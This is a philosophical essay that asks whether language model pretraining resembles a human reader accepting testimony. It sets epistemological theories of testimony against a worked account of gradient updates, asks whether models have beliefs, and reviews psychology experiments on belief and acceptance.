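# How language model pretraining differs from a human reader accepting testimony

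## What is the comparison, and when does a difference matter?

A person who has never been to Australia can learn from an encyclopedia that Canberra is the capital. A language model, a neural network trained to predict text, can state the same fact because the same page was in its training data. In both cases, somebody who knew the capital wrote a sentence that partly explains why the person or model later gives the right answer. Philosophers call the person's way of learning testimony, and they have long argued about when it gives a belief good support. They have written far less about whether the model's training also counts as testimony.

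### Learning from what others say

In philosophy, testimony includes every case in which one person tells another something, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces much of what people know about history, science and politics to it. An earlier Stanford entry under the same title has a stricter definition, on which a speaker testifies only by asserting a declarative sentence to an audience of one or more people. An encyclopedia page meets both definitions, since its writers assert things to whoever reads it. The choice of definition matters more for a language model, because it is not obvious that a training run contains an audience. It is better to start from the broad sense, in which testimony is what speakers and writers say or write, taken as a source of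 belief for others.

Testimonial justification is the support a belief has because the believer learned it from what someone said or wrote. A quiz contestant who guesses that Canberra is Australia's capital has at best a true belief without testimonial support. A visitor who has watched parliament sit there has support for the belief, but mostly from perception. A justified belief can also fall short of knowledge, because even a well-supported belief can be false.

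*The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026) uses a road closure to illustrate the oldest disagreement about what it takes to get this support. If a friend whom you know to be truthful and usually right tells you that the main road is closed, and you believe it, almost everyone agrees that your belief is justified. The disagreement arises when the news comes from a new neighbour about whom you know nothing good or bad.

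Reductionists think that a hearer needs positive reasons, beyond the neighbour's word, to think the testimony reliable, and that those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Global reductionists ask for reasons to trust testimony in general, while local reductionists ask for reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. Elizabeth Fricker, a local reductionist whom DuVall discusses, holds that a hearer should always assess whether the speaker is sincere and competent. The encyclopedia's reader might meet the reductionists' demand if they have previously found such books correct on matters they could observe for themselves.

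Anti-reductionists think the hearer may believe the neighbour by default. The hearer loses this right only on acquiring a defeater, which is information that removes or weakens the justification a belief would otherwise have. An example is the discovery that the neighbour enjoys sending newcomers the long way round. Some anti-reductionists demand more of the hearer. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson hold that the hearer must also be watching for defeaters, closely enough to notice any that are there.

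On the assurance view, a speaker who tells a hearer something takes responsibility to the hearer for its truth, and this assurance is at least part of what justifies the hearer's belief. The hearer has to be the person addressed and recognise that the speaker is offering a reason to believe. It is already debatable whether a writer can give this assurance to an unknown reader through a printed page.

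Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to yield true beliefs, even if the believer can't defend it. Testimony involves two processes, the speaker's production of the claim and the hearer's handling of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes versions of reliabilism that count either process alone or both together. The hearer must be reasonably good at filtering out falsehoods if the hearer's process counts, but has almost nothing to do if only the speaker's does.

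These positions can be combined. Jennifer Lackey, for example, requires both a reliable speaker and a hearer with enough reason to trust the speaker that doing so is not irrational.

### How a model comes to state a fact

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes two main stages in making a chatbot, of which pretraining is the first and by far the larger. Developers assemble a corpus of text, often trillions of words long, from websites, books, articles and computer code. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a document, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then slightly changes the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token more probable. This change is called a gradient update. If the document reads "The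 capital of Australia is Canberra", one update makes "Canberra" a little more probable after the preceding words, but nothing in the procedure labels the sentence as true, or even as a claim.

Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text plausibly but poor at following instructions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant that answers in its own voice. They train it further on chosen examples of prompts and responses, and then on people's rankings of different answers.

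Pretraining and post-training affect a model's output differently. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, compared 66 pretraining checkpoints, or saved stages, of two model families with later post-trained versions of one of them. Models' stock denial of having a mind was almost absent from the pretraining text but frequent in the small set of example dialogues that developers used afterwards. A chatbot's output about itself may therefore owe little to the pretraining text, so it is a poor test of what pretraining teaches. The fact that Canberra is Australia's capital is a better test, because it appears throughout that text and developers have no special reason to drill it later.

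A trained model can also read in context, which means processing text in a user's prompt with no change to its parameters. The prompts in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) contain a twenty-week log of when two informants, Oren and Teo, were right, followed by a question about which of them the model would consult. This puts the model in something like a hearer's position, because it has a track record for each informant. But Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, points out that a correction in an ordinary chat can change the answers in that session but does not carry over to the next.

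Someone reading an encyclopedia takes in the page and is changed by it at the same time, and can think about the sentence on Canberra while coming to remember it. In a language model, these happen separately. Text in a prompt can affect an answer in quite flexible ways, but it doesn't leave a lasting change in the model, as text does during pretraining. Testimony therefore has to be compared with pretraining, where a model acquires most of what it can state.

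### The case for the analogy

The case for comparing pretraining to accepting testimony is stronger than the machinery might suggest, partly because neither learner finds out much alone. According to Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, most reductionists and anti-reductionists agree that testimony may be the only way to acquire anything like the range of knowledge people credit themselves with. A model trained only on text depends entirely on what other people have observed and measured, since it has never had a sensor pointed at anything. Reynolds lists reports by perceivers, explanations that teachers have corrected, and institutional records among the things that even a text-only system inherits.

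The dependence also involves what the sentences mean. A detective can learn about a stranger from a fingerprint, but this isn't testimony, because the print has no content that the detective comes to believe. The encyclopedia's reader does come to believe the content of the sentence on Canberra. Something similar seems to hold for the model, since training on many such pages makes it answer "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital, as well as giving it an encyclopedic tone. If the parliament had stayed in Melbourne, where it sat until 1927, the pages would have been different, and so would the reader's answer and the model's.

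The model cannot check what is in its corpus, but that is no objection, because people mostly cannot check what they are told either. A rule that disqualified learners for not checking independently would also rule out most of a school education. A standard complaint against global reductionism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to C. A. J. Coady, is that a hearer who wanted to confirm that testimony about history, medicine or biology is generally reliable would have to verify a great many of the facts in person, and hardly anyone has the time.

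Another argument works by elimination. The model did not perceive that Canberra is the capital, did not prove it, and does not remember having been there. Of the usual sources of knowledge, that leaves only testimony. This is suggestive, but an opponent can reply that philosophers drew up the list with people in mind, so it may not be complete for machines.

In a thought experiment by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory-deprivation chamber, and her only contact with the world is text on a screen. Mandelkern and Linzen use the case to discuss whether Izzy's words refer to things outside. Reynolds accepts that they may, but stresses that Izzy cannot perceive the world, measure it or intervene in it. Still, it would be strange to deny that Izzy could learn from the screen which city is Australia's capital. If so, the lack of senses does not by itself separate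 a model from a hearer. The example shows no more than that, because Izzy is presumably a person who wonders about what appears on the screen, and that may be why it seems so clear that she can learn from it.

### The model as hearer

Most philosophers writing about AI and testimony have asked about the opposite direction, from the model to the user. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, identifies three assumptions in mainstream accounts that rule machines out as testifiers: a testifier must have intentions, be assessable as a rational and responsible agent, and be something one can trust. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, proposes to set the problem aside by treating an AI system as if it were a human testifier whenever that helps us decide when to rely on it. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence,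 and AI* (2025) argues that models cannot make assertions at all.

In pretraining, the model receives assertions that people made, at least in the human-written part of the corpus. Most of those people had intentions and could answer for what they wrote. So someone can accept every reason for denying that a chatbot testifies and still wonder whether it learned by testimony. Theories of testimonial justification also fit this question better than the usual question of whether chatbots testify. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* observes that the dispute between reductionists and their opponents is about what has to be true of hearers.

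Reynolds briefly considers the hearer's side and rejects the analogy, saying that a text-trained model inherits the artifacts of testimonial practice but is not "a normal hearer who trusts under standing norms". That seems right but incomplete. Many people are not normal hearers either, and we still need to find out which departures from the normal case remove a belief's support.

Pretraining differs from this kind of reading in four main ways. The encyclopedia's reader either accepts the claim about Canberra or doesn't, whereas a gradient update adjusts the parameters to make the text more probable whatever it claims, which is hard to describe as acceptance. The reader can stop to question a date that looks wrong or a page that looks vandalised, but the basic training procedure has no separate step for weighing a document's credibility before learning from it. A person usually reads the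 page once and may go back to it, while a corpus can contain one copy of a text or hundreds, and each copy produces further updates. Finally, the encyclopedia's contributors were addressing human readers, not a language model.

### Two tests for a difference

Any two things differ in countless ways, so a list of differences proves little. Bell adapts a rule from Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science who wrote on analogy in the 1960s. Under Hesse's rule, an analogy supports an inference from a familiar thing to an unfamiliar one when they share observable features, those features are causally related to the property of interest in the familiar thing, and no essential difference between the two is known. Bell revises the rule so that the shared features may ground the property instead of causing it, which is needed for properties like justification. Bell also counts a difference against the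 analogy only if it would undermine the link between the shared features and the property.

Bell is writing about AI speakers, but the rule also applies to hearers. Here the familiar thing is the human reader, and the property is testimonial justification. For each difference, we have to ask whether it breaks the connection between learning from other people's words and having a well-supported belief.

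The reader sees ink on paper, and the model receives numbered tokens. A person who reads the encyclopedia in braille sees no ink either, but nobody thinks their belief about Canberra is worse supported, and the change of format doesn't make it more likely to be false. How well a belief is supported and how likely it is to be false are separate considerations, and each can be used to test whether a difference matters.

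In the human-case test, we look for a person who lacks the same feature the model lacks and ask whether people would still credit that person with testimonial justification. Young children are the standard example. A three-year-old has not lived long enough to have good independent reasons for thinking a parent reliable, yet still seems to learn from what the parent says. Critics of reductionism conclude that such reasons cannot be necessary for testimonial justification.

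The test can also give the opposite result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a case of Lackey's in which Quinn is so infatuated with a friend, Kevin, that he believes whatever Kevin says. Kevin truthfully tells Quinn that he is moving to Brooklyn. Quinn believes him, but would have done so despite massive evidence that Kevin was lying. Critics argue that Quinn does not know that Kevin is moving, because his belief is insensitive to counterevidence. Their argument is about knowledge, and extending it to justification takes a further step, but it suggests that this insensitivity affects the epistemic status of Quinn's belief and is not just a quirk of how he learns.

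The verdicts depend partly on one's theory of testimony. A firm reductionist can deny that the child's belief is justified, or can follow Fricker, who requires positive reasons of adults but exempts children in the developmental phase. It is fair to ask whether that exemption could also apply to a model in pretraining. Taking the differences one at a time raises a more serious problem, because people who lack one feature of the normal hearer usually have the others. The child cannot vet a parent but can ask "why?" and will later be able to check, whereas a model in pretraining may lack several of these features at once. Finding a human counterpart for each gap therefore does not show that a learner with all of the gaps would have justified beliefs.

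The truth-tracking test is whether the missing feature changes how well the resulting belief tracks the truth. Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" in a modest sense that is enough here, to mean patterned support that lets one expect success to survive checks and extend to neighbouring cases. Correctly naming Canberra as Australia's capital counts for something, but it counts for more if the same way of learning also gives the right capitals for Canada and Turkey, and if it would have given a different answer had the facts, and the reports of them, been different. Researchers can test much of this by training models with and without a given feature and counting the errors.

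The comparison has to give the model and the human reader the same texts. Reynolds notes that dense propaganda can leave traces in a model as persistent as those left by a literature built on measurement. A model trained on such propaganda will often be wrong, but so might a person who had read nothing else. The errors would then reflect faulty sources rather than a difference between the learners.

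Reliabilists will think the truth-tracking test nearly settles whether a difference matters, but others need not agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hearer who gets reports about traffic on two different roads, one from Rebecca and one from Umar. Rebecca is reliable and Umar is not, but the hearer has no reason to prefer either. Reliabilists who count the speaker's reliability seem to have to say that only the belief based on Rebecca's report is justified, which critics find hard to accept. Defenders of the assurance view have the opposite complaint, because on their account it can matter that nobody addressed the learner even if this causes no extra errors. The tests can therefore give different results, and when they do, the answer depends on which theory of justification one holds.

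### Whether there is a belief to justify

The comparison assumes that pretraining can leave a model with belief-like states that could be justified. These are internal states that carry a claim, shape the model's outputs across many different prompts, and can be wrong. The model does not need to be conscious or have a mind much like a human one. David Chalmers has suggested looking in models for "generalized propositional attitudes", which share some features of human belief and lack others. States of that kind would be enough for the comparison.

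Even so, the assumption is controversial. Millière and Buckner describe a range of views. Some regard talk of a model's beliefs as a category error, while Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that if people are right to say that a model answered their question, they are also right to ascribe to it the beliefs that answering presupposes. Krzanowski and Lipińska's *The Epistemological AI Turn* (2026) holds that models lack belief and cannot evaluate truth. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) cites the way pretraining works as a reason to think that models lack even implicit beliefs about what words mean.

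The experimental evidence poses problems for both sides. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose that a belief-like state should be accurate, coherent, detectable by one method across different subjects, and used in producing outputs. In tests that Millière and Buckner report, researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activity. The probes learned to pick out true statements from a set but did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. This result is at least as much evidence against the probes as against the model having beliefs. A more direct reason to doubt that models have beliefs is that their answers can change when a prompt is reworded. That doubt is stronger for an obscure claim that a model produces under only one phrasing than for Canberra, which a model can be expected to name whether it is asked for Australia's capital, its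 seat of parliament or the city with the embassies.

If models turn out to have no belief-like states, the question of testimonial justification does not arise for them, as it does not for the encyclopedia, which contains many truths but has no beliefs. The human-case test would not apply either, because there would be no hearer to compare with the child or Quinn. The truth-tracking test would still apply, with "output" in place of "belief". People would still need to know how far to rely on a model's output, and that would depend just as much as before on whether training filtered out falsehoods or repeated them a hundred times.

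## What does one training step do to a model?

Whether a gradient update resembles accepting a claim depends partly on what the update changes. Suppose a training document contains the false sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney". The model learns to predict one token at a time, so training never handles the claim as a unit. The claim affects training only because "Sydney" is the token that follows "The capital of Australia is".

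### From a prediction to a change in the parameters

For each possible next token, the network computes a score, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. It raises *e* to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results. Real vocabularies contain many thousands of tokens, but suppose there are only three, and the network gives Canberra a probability of 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1.

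The loss measures how badly this prediction fitted the document. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, set out the usual formula, the cross-entropy loss, for an audience of philosophers. For a single observed token it comes down to:

loss = −log p(observed token, given the preceding tokens)

If the network gives the observed token, "Sydney", a probability of 0.3, the loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. The loss would be zero if the probability were 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

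The gradient on the scores tells us how the loss would respond to a small change in each of them. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) has a short derivation. In terms of the scores, the loss is minus the observed token's score, plus the logarithm of the sum of *e* to the power of every score. Differentiating this gives, for each candidate:

gradient on the score = predicted probability − observed value

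The observed value is 1 for the token in the document and 0 for all the others. For Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, the gradient is therefore (0.6, −0.7, 0.1). Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers the scores of Canberra and Melbourne and raises Sydney's. A step of size 1, applied directly to the scores, changes the three probabilities to about 0.32, 0.59 and 0.09, so a single false sentence nearly doubles the probability of Sydney.

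Real training uses a far smaller step size, or learning rate, which Ren (2025) describes as "usually very small" in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. A step of 0.01 on the scores would raise Sydney's probability only from 0.300 to about 0.303. Training also changes the scores only indirectly, by adjusting the parameters that produce them, each according to its influence on the loss. One update usually combines the gradients from many tokens in different documents.

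The network uses the same parameters in every context, so a step on one sentence also affects predictions in others. Ren shows that how much a small step on one input changes the prediction for another depends on how far the same parameters influence both predictions. In an experiment with handwritten digits, a step on an image of a 4 raised the probability of the label "4" for an image of a 9, but hardly affected the prediction for a 0. Similarly, a step on the Sydney sentence should change predictions more after "Australia's capital city is" than after "The tallest mountain in Peru is".

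### Why a surprising word pushes harder

The same calculation can be done for documents that continue with Canberra or Melbourne.

| Next word in the document | Loss | Gradient on the scores (Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne) | Probability of that word, before and after a step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.51 | (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.60 → 0.74 |
| Sydney | 1.20 | (0.6, −0.7, 0.1) | 0.30 → 0.59 |
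| Melbourne | 2.30 | (0.6, 0.3, −0.9) | 0.10 → 0.31 |

A training step raises the score of the word that actually comes next, and raises it more the less the network expected that word. By contrast, a careful reader who is fairly confident that Canberra is Australia's capital, and then reads on some page that it is Melbourne, will probably trust the page less and may not change their mind about the capital at all. Standard pretraining has no stage before the update at which the model could discount the page in this way, although *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) has a model generate some reasoning before it predicts.

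The gradient on the parameters, like the gradient on the scores, tends to be larger when the model gave the observed token a lower probability. In *ProFit*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that the gradient on the parameters is at least γ(1 − p) in size, where p is the probability of the observed token and γ is a positive constant. The proof assumes that the parameters can move the scores in any direction, at least locally. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) reports that the measured gradient over all of a model's parameters was roughly proportional to 1 − p. Both papers are about later stages of training, but Liu and colleagues use the same loss as pretraining.

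A word can be surprising even when the claim it belongs to is plausible. If the document reads "The capital of Australia is, of course, Canberra", the network may give the first comma a lower probability than the city. Liu and colleagues used one language model to sort the tokens in a set of answers into those that carried the reasoning and those that were interchangeable matters of style, then looked up the probabilities a second model gave them. The improbable tokens were mostly stylistic. Many of the larger updates in training are therefore probably about wording, since the loss penalizes predicting a good paraphrase just as it penalizes predicting the wrong city.

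Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, studied how training on a surprising text affects a model's answers about other things. With the help of a language model, they wrote 1,320 texts, each containing a keyword such as a colour or a place. After training on a text that associates joy with vermilion, the model began to give vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. This spillover was greater when the model had assigned the keyword a lower probability in its text before training, and there was very little when that probability was above about one in a thousand. When the text was only placed in the prompt instead of being used for training, the link between low keyword probability and spillover was much weaker.

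These results don't isolate a single step, because the main experiments repeated each text over 20 to 40 consecutive updates. Sun and colleagues say they cannot explain the mechanism, but they reduced the surprise directly by rewriting the worst texts so that intermediate explanations led up to the keyword. The median spillover fell by 75% in one family of models and by 50% in two others, which is fairly good evidence that surprise caused the spillover.

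Surprise also affects people's memories. Sun and colleagues point to work on the hippocampus, where novelty triggers the encoding of new memories. A reader may remember for years a page that called Melbourne Australia's capital, because the claim was so odd. But the reader can still think the page is wrong, while the training update leaves a trace of the page in the model by making "Melbourne" a more probable answer.

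A strong push from one training step does not mean that the model will keep the claim. Suppose twenty documents have the same opening, and nineteen continue with Canberra and one with Sydney. When the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.05, the Sydney document pushes Sydney's score up by 0.95 units, and the other nineteen each push it down by 0.05, for a total of 0.95. The pushes cancel, so the probability settles at 0.05, the share of documents that continue with Sydney. The stronger push from a rare word keeps the model's probabilities in line with the frequencies in its corpus and does not make the model especially prone to accept unlikely claims.

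### Asserting and reporting

If the false sentence follows a warning, as in "It is a common mistake that the capital of Australia is Sydney", a person who trusts the writer will conclude that Sydney is not the capital. In training, the loss on the last token is still minus the logarithm of Sydney's probability, now given a longer run of preceding tokens, and the gradient on the scores is still predicted minus observed. If the network still gives Sydney a probability of 0.3, the loss is 1.20 and the gradient is the same as for the false assertion. The formula has no term for whether the writer is asserting a sentence, denying it, quoting an opponent or writing dialogue for a character in a novel.

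The warning can affect the training step only by changing the probabilities the model assigns. A network can reduce its loss by giving popular errors a high probability after openings like "It is a common mistake that" and a low one elsewhere. Suppose it gives Sydney a probability of 0.8 after the warning and 0.05 without it. The sentence with the warning then has a loss of 0.22 and pushes Sydney's score up by 0.2 units instead of 0.7. How much this also raises Sydney's score in the plain sentence depends on how much the two predictions rely on the same parameters.

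A model can therefore separate asserting a claim from reporting one only by using what it has learned about contexts, and early in training it has not learned much. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) shows that models can learn something of this kind. Ordinary next-token training was enough to make them absorb more from statements that seemed to come from a reliable source.

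A travel writer might begin, "The capital of Australia is Sydney. Or so many visitors think." A human reader reinterprets the first sentence after reading the second. But the network predicts each token only from earlier ones, so the gradient on the scores at "Sydney" is the same as if the writer had stopped there. The later tokens add their own gradients, from which the model may learn that such remarks tend to follow popular errors.

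### A claim about Australia or a claim about texts

Suppose that after training on many such documents, the model's most probable continuation of "The capital of Australia is" has become Sydney. We could say the model has learned that Sydney is the capital, or that people write this in texts of this kind. A human reader can learn either thing from the same page. For example, a historian of astronomy may be able to finish a medieval author's sentences about the crystal spheres that carry the planets without believing the spheres exist. The difference matters for the comparison with testimony because testimony is supposed to justify the reader's belief about Australia, not just a belief about what people write.

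The second description is closer to how statisticians would define the task. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, classify pretraining as distribution estimation, in which a model learns how probable each string of words is in the source that produced the training text. Reading those probabilities as probabilities of events in the world requires assuming that what people say matches what is true, which Wagner and Abend think is generally false. They cite evidence that models completing a sentence about a coin toss favour heads, even when the prompt describes the coin as fair, and that models tend to describe bananas as green. People seldom mention that a banana is yellow, so a model that reproduced their writing perfectly would get the colour wrong.

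Reynolds reports Ruyant's (2026) view that language models represent a class of appropriate linguistic production, not the world. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) takes an intermediate position, that a model imitates the simplified picture of the world that people hold and express in their writing. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a more technical reason for caution. Next-token prediction pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation, which has the same author and style, rather than with an independent description of the same state of affairs. A model trained this way should therefore devote some of its capacity to wording, though the paper presents this part of its argument as heuristic.

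Even so, it is hard to predict text well without representing facts. For example, a travel article might begin "From the Australian capital, the drive to Sydney takes about". A network that has linked "the Australian capital" to Canberra, and Canberra to its place on the map, can give "three hours" a high probability even if the sentence was not in its training data. There are far too many sentences like this for a model to memorise a continuation for each, and a stored fact helps with all of them. Gomes and Shyam add that knowledge someone else has written down can be a basis for further knowledge, without direct contact with the things it is about.

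*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) proves a stronger result for very simple worlds, which have a finite number of states and fixed rules for which symbol may come next, much as a board game has legal moves. If a model allows exactly the permitted symbols after every possible sequence, it has recovered the structure of that world. But every sequence in this setting obeys the world's rules, whereas a careless writer can produce a false sentence such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney."

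Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* why a model trained on partly false text might keep track of truth. Each of their artificial training sequences contains two statements, such as one about the capital of France and one about Churchill's nationality. In some sequences both statements are correct, and in the rest both are filled in at random. A network that uses the first statement to identify the kind of sequence will predict the second statement better. The small networks they trained first memorised the facts and then, more slowly, developed an internal signal that separated true sequences from false ones.

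This works only if falsehoods also cluster in real text. In a collection of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same article were both marked as certainly not having happened about twice as often as they would be if such events occurred independently. This support is indirect, since an article can correctly report that something did not happen. A more serious limitation here is that "true" in their artificial data means whatever usually accompanies a subject in training. If most documents named Sydney as Australia's capital, the same signal would mark Sydney as true.

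We cannot tell from the objective alone which description is right, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. One network might store a single fact about Australia's capital and use it everywhere, while another has many separate habits for different kinds of document. If both give every token in the corpus the same probability, they have the same loss. Researchers can still test whether they behave differently on new questions. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) reports that models finetuned on plain statements of new facts tend to learn which words occur together, which is enough for simple questions but not for reasoning with the fact. Texts that conveyed a fact indirectly, so that word co-occurrence could not capture it, worked much better. The experiments did not cover pretraining from scratch, where a model sees the same fact in many more forms.

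The vermilion result doesn't fit either description very well. Learning that people associate joy with vermilion gives no reason to think that sand is vermilion, and neither does learning that some texts make the association. At least in the short run, the updates seem to have had a cruder effect, making the model more likely to produce the word "vermilion" whenever a colour was needed.

Theories of mental representation offer another way to choose between the descriptions. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), most of them agree that what an internal state represents depends on what it carries information about and on the history of selection or learning that gave it its function. The state that leads a model to answer "Canberra" carries information about which city is Australia's capital and also about what people write, since the first largely causes the second. Its history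 is ambiguous too, because training kept the state for helping to predict text, but it helped because most writers had the capital right.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) suggests that developers could remove some of this ambiguity. If they finetuned a model to be truthful, or trained it on text selected for being true, its internal states could acquire the function of being truthful and so count as beliefs. With selected text, the loss and its gradient would be the same as before, and only the way developers chose the documents would differ.

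## Must a hearer accept what is said, and does a model?

Pretraining has no step in which the model accepts a sentence as true, whereas the encyclopedia's reader presumably accepts what the page says about Canberra. This difference may be smaller than it seems. Philosophers disagree about whether accepting a claim is something a hearer does or only a state the hearer ends up in, and psychologists have evidence that people often come to believe a sentence without deciding to.

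### Belief and acceptance

A person can understand the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney", meaning they know what would make it true, without thinking about it further. They can also entertain it, as a novelist might when imagining how the country would have developed with its government in Sydney. They can do both without believing it. Someone who believed it would expect to find the embassies in Sydney and would go there if they wanted to watch parliament.

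In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, L. Jonathan Cohen (1992) contrasts belief, a passive feeling, with acceptance, an active policy of treating a claim as a premise when reasoning or deciding what to do. Cohen asks whether a jury's verdict should express belief or acceptance. A juror who has heard a confession that the judge then rules inadmissible may be unable to stop believing that the defendant did it, but can still reason towards a verdict without using the confession. Belief also comes in degrees, from an inkling to certainty, while a person either adopts a premise or doesn't.

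Writers on testimony usually use "acceptance" to mean taking what someone says to be true, which is less deliberate than adopting a policy in Cohen's sense. A reader who believes that Canberra is the capital after reading the encyclopedia has accepted the claim in this way, even without adopting any policy about it. This is the sense that matters for testimonial justification, though Cohen's policy will be useful again in discussing post-training.

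### What Burge's principle requires

Tyler Burge's "Content Preservation" (1993) defends the hearer's right to believe by default. According to Graham's *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (2018), Burge's Acceptance Principle entitles a person to accept a proposition that they find intelligible and someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Burge thinks the principle has an a priori basis, one that does not rest on observing how often people tell the truth. Graham has three doubts about Burge's argument for the principle, but the principle could be correct even if the argument fails.

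The principle seems to require only that the hearer end up with a belief, although the word "accept" suggests an act, since we normally give people permission to do things. An entitlement, in Burge's sense, is a right to hold a belief, and a person can have it without having a reason. Burge also thinks that people are entitled to rely on perception. Someone who sees a tree simply finds themselves believing that a tree is there, and nobody thinks the belief is worse for that. If an entitlement can cover perceptual beliefs, it can presumably cover a belief that just arises when a person hears a sentence.

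It does require that the state arise from something the hearer understands and the speaker presents as true. A choirboy who has memorised a Latin hymn without knowing Latin doesn't meet the first condition. A theatregoer who believes a line because a character says it on stage doesn't meet the second, because the actor did not present the line as true. These conditions will be a bigger problem for a model than the lack of an act of accepting.

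### Does understanding already bring belief?

Descartes thought that people first grasp an idea and then decide whether to assent to it. Spinoza thought that grasping an idea already involves believing it, and that disbelief is a later correction. *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) illustrates the difference with two libraries. In the Cartesian library, the librarian puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on nonfiction, so a book without a tag is one that nobody has assessed. In the Spinozan library, only fiction gets a tag, so a novel that hasn't been tagged yet looks like nonfiction. Both systems give the same answers once the librarian has finished, so an experimenter has to interrupt the work to tell them apart.

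Gilbert and colleagues tested 35 students who thought they were learning Hopi vocabulary. Each student read invented definitions such as "A twyrin is a doctor", most of them followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials, a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after that word, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. The interruption hardly affected later memory for true definitions, which students identified correctly 55% of the time without it and 58% with it. For false definitions, correct identifications fell from 55% to 35% with the interruption, and students mistook them for true ones more often (33% of the time, up from 21%). A general habit of guessing "true" would not explain this well, because when students misjudged definitions they had never seen, they called them false more often than true.

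Two further experiments had similar results. In one, 20 women watched videos of smiling men. Interruption reduced the women's correct identification of fake smiles from 65% to 35%, and it made no difference whether they learned that a smile was fake before or after seeing it. In the other, students learned facts about an invented animal, the glark. Speed-reading a false sentence about glarks reduced their correct rejections of it about ten seconds later from 83% to 76%.

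Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Malone then tested whether such falsehoods affect decisions. In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), they had people read crime reports in which the colour of the text marked some statements as false. Some readers also had to watch for the digit 5. *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?* reports that these distracted readers recommended average prison terms of 11.15 years when the false statements made the crime seem worse and 5.83 years when they made it seem less serious, compared with 7.03 and 6.03 years for undistracted readers. The distracted readers used the false statements in their judgments, as well as misremembering which were labelled false. *Belief* makes the general point that people use information they accept under distraction as premises in their inferences.

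Critics have attacked both the results and the interpretation. Peters (2017), in *On the Automaticity and Ethics of Belief*, points out that distraction might itself cause the belief, since people could stay neutral about a sentence under normal conditions and believe it by default only when overloaded. Peters also describes an experiment by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), who showed people a face with a statement such as "This person thinks that things turn out for the best", marked as true, false or of unknown truth. A moment later, participants judged whether a string of letters, such as "optimist", was an English word. They were faster after a statement marked as true than after one of unknown truth. If understanding a statement meant believing it, they should have been equally fast after both.

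Prior knowledge seems to matter too. In *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019) repeated the Hopi experiment with claims about the real world. When the claims were plausible, people mistook false for true more often than true for false, as Gilbert and colleagues would predict, but when the claims were implausible, the pattern reversed. Peters reports a similar finding by Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009), whose distracted participants showed no sign of accepting that soft soap is edible. In another experiment by Richter and colleagues, people quickly judged whether the last word of a sentence was spelled correctly. They did better on correctly spelled words when the sentence was true and on misspelled words when it was false, although nobody had asked them to consider its truth.

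Memory studies also count against the Spinozan library, in which true information has no tag and so should be harder to tell from unchecked information. In *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, Nadarevic and Bell (2024) showed 208 people advertising claims with a "true" badge, a "false" badge or no badge. They used a statistical model to separate memory for the badges from guessing, whereas the percentages in the earlier experiments combine the two. Among people who saw mostly true claims, the estimated chance of remembering the badge on a recognised claim was 62% for true claims and 66% for false ones. Among those who saw mostly false claims, it was 61% for true claims and 57% for false ones. Neither difference was statistically significant.

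Other experiments suggest that people are credulous even when nothing distracts them. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, played crime reports to 74 students and told them that one of the two voices gave only false information. The students still judged the offender more harshly when the false details made the crime worse, by about half a standard deviation, whether or not they were also counting verbs. This counts against both the theory that people reject falsehoods if they have attention to spare and the idea that they carefully decide what to believe. Pantazi and colleagues found a much weaker bias when they presented the statements as a list, as many experiments that favour Descartes do.

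*Illusory implications* (Mikell and Powell, 2025) reports three experiments with more than a thousand people, who were shown false statements after being warned that some statements would be false. One false statement was that no US astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986. People who had seen it were later less inclined to agree with the true statement that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003. Repetition can make a sentence feel familiar and so seem truer, but familiarity doesn't explain why a different sentence should seem less true. The effects were small, but they look like effects of believing the false statements.

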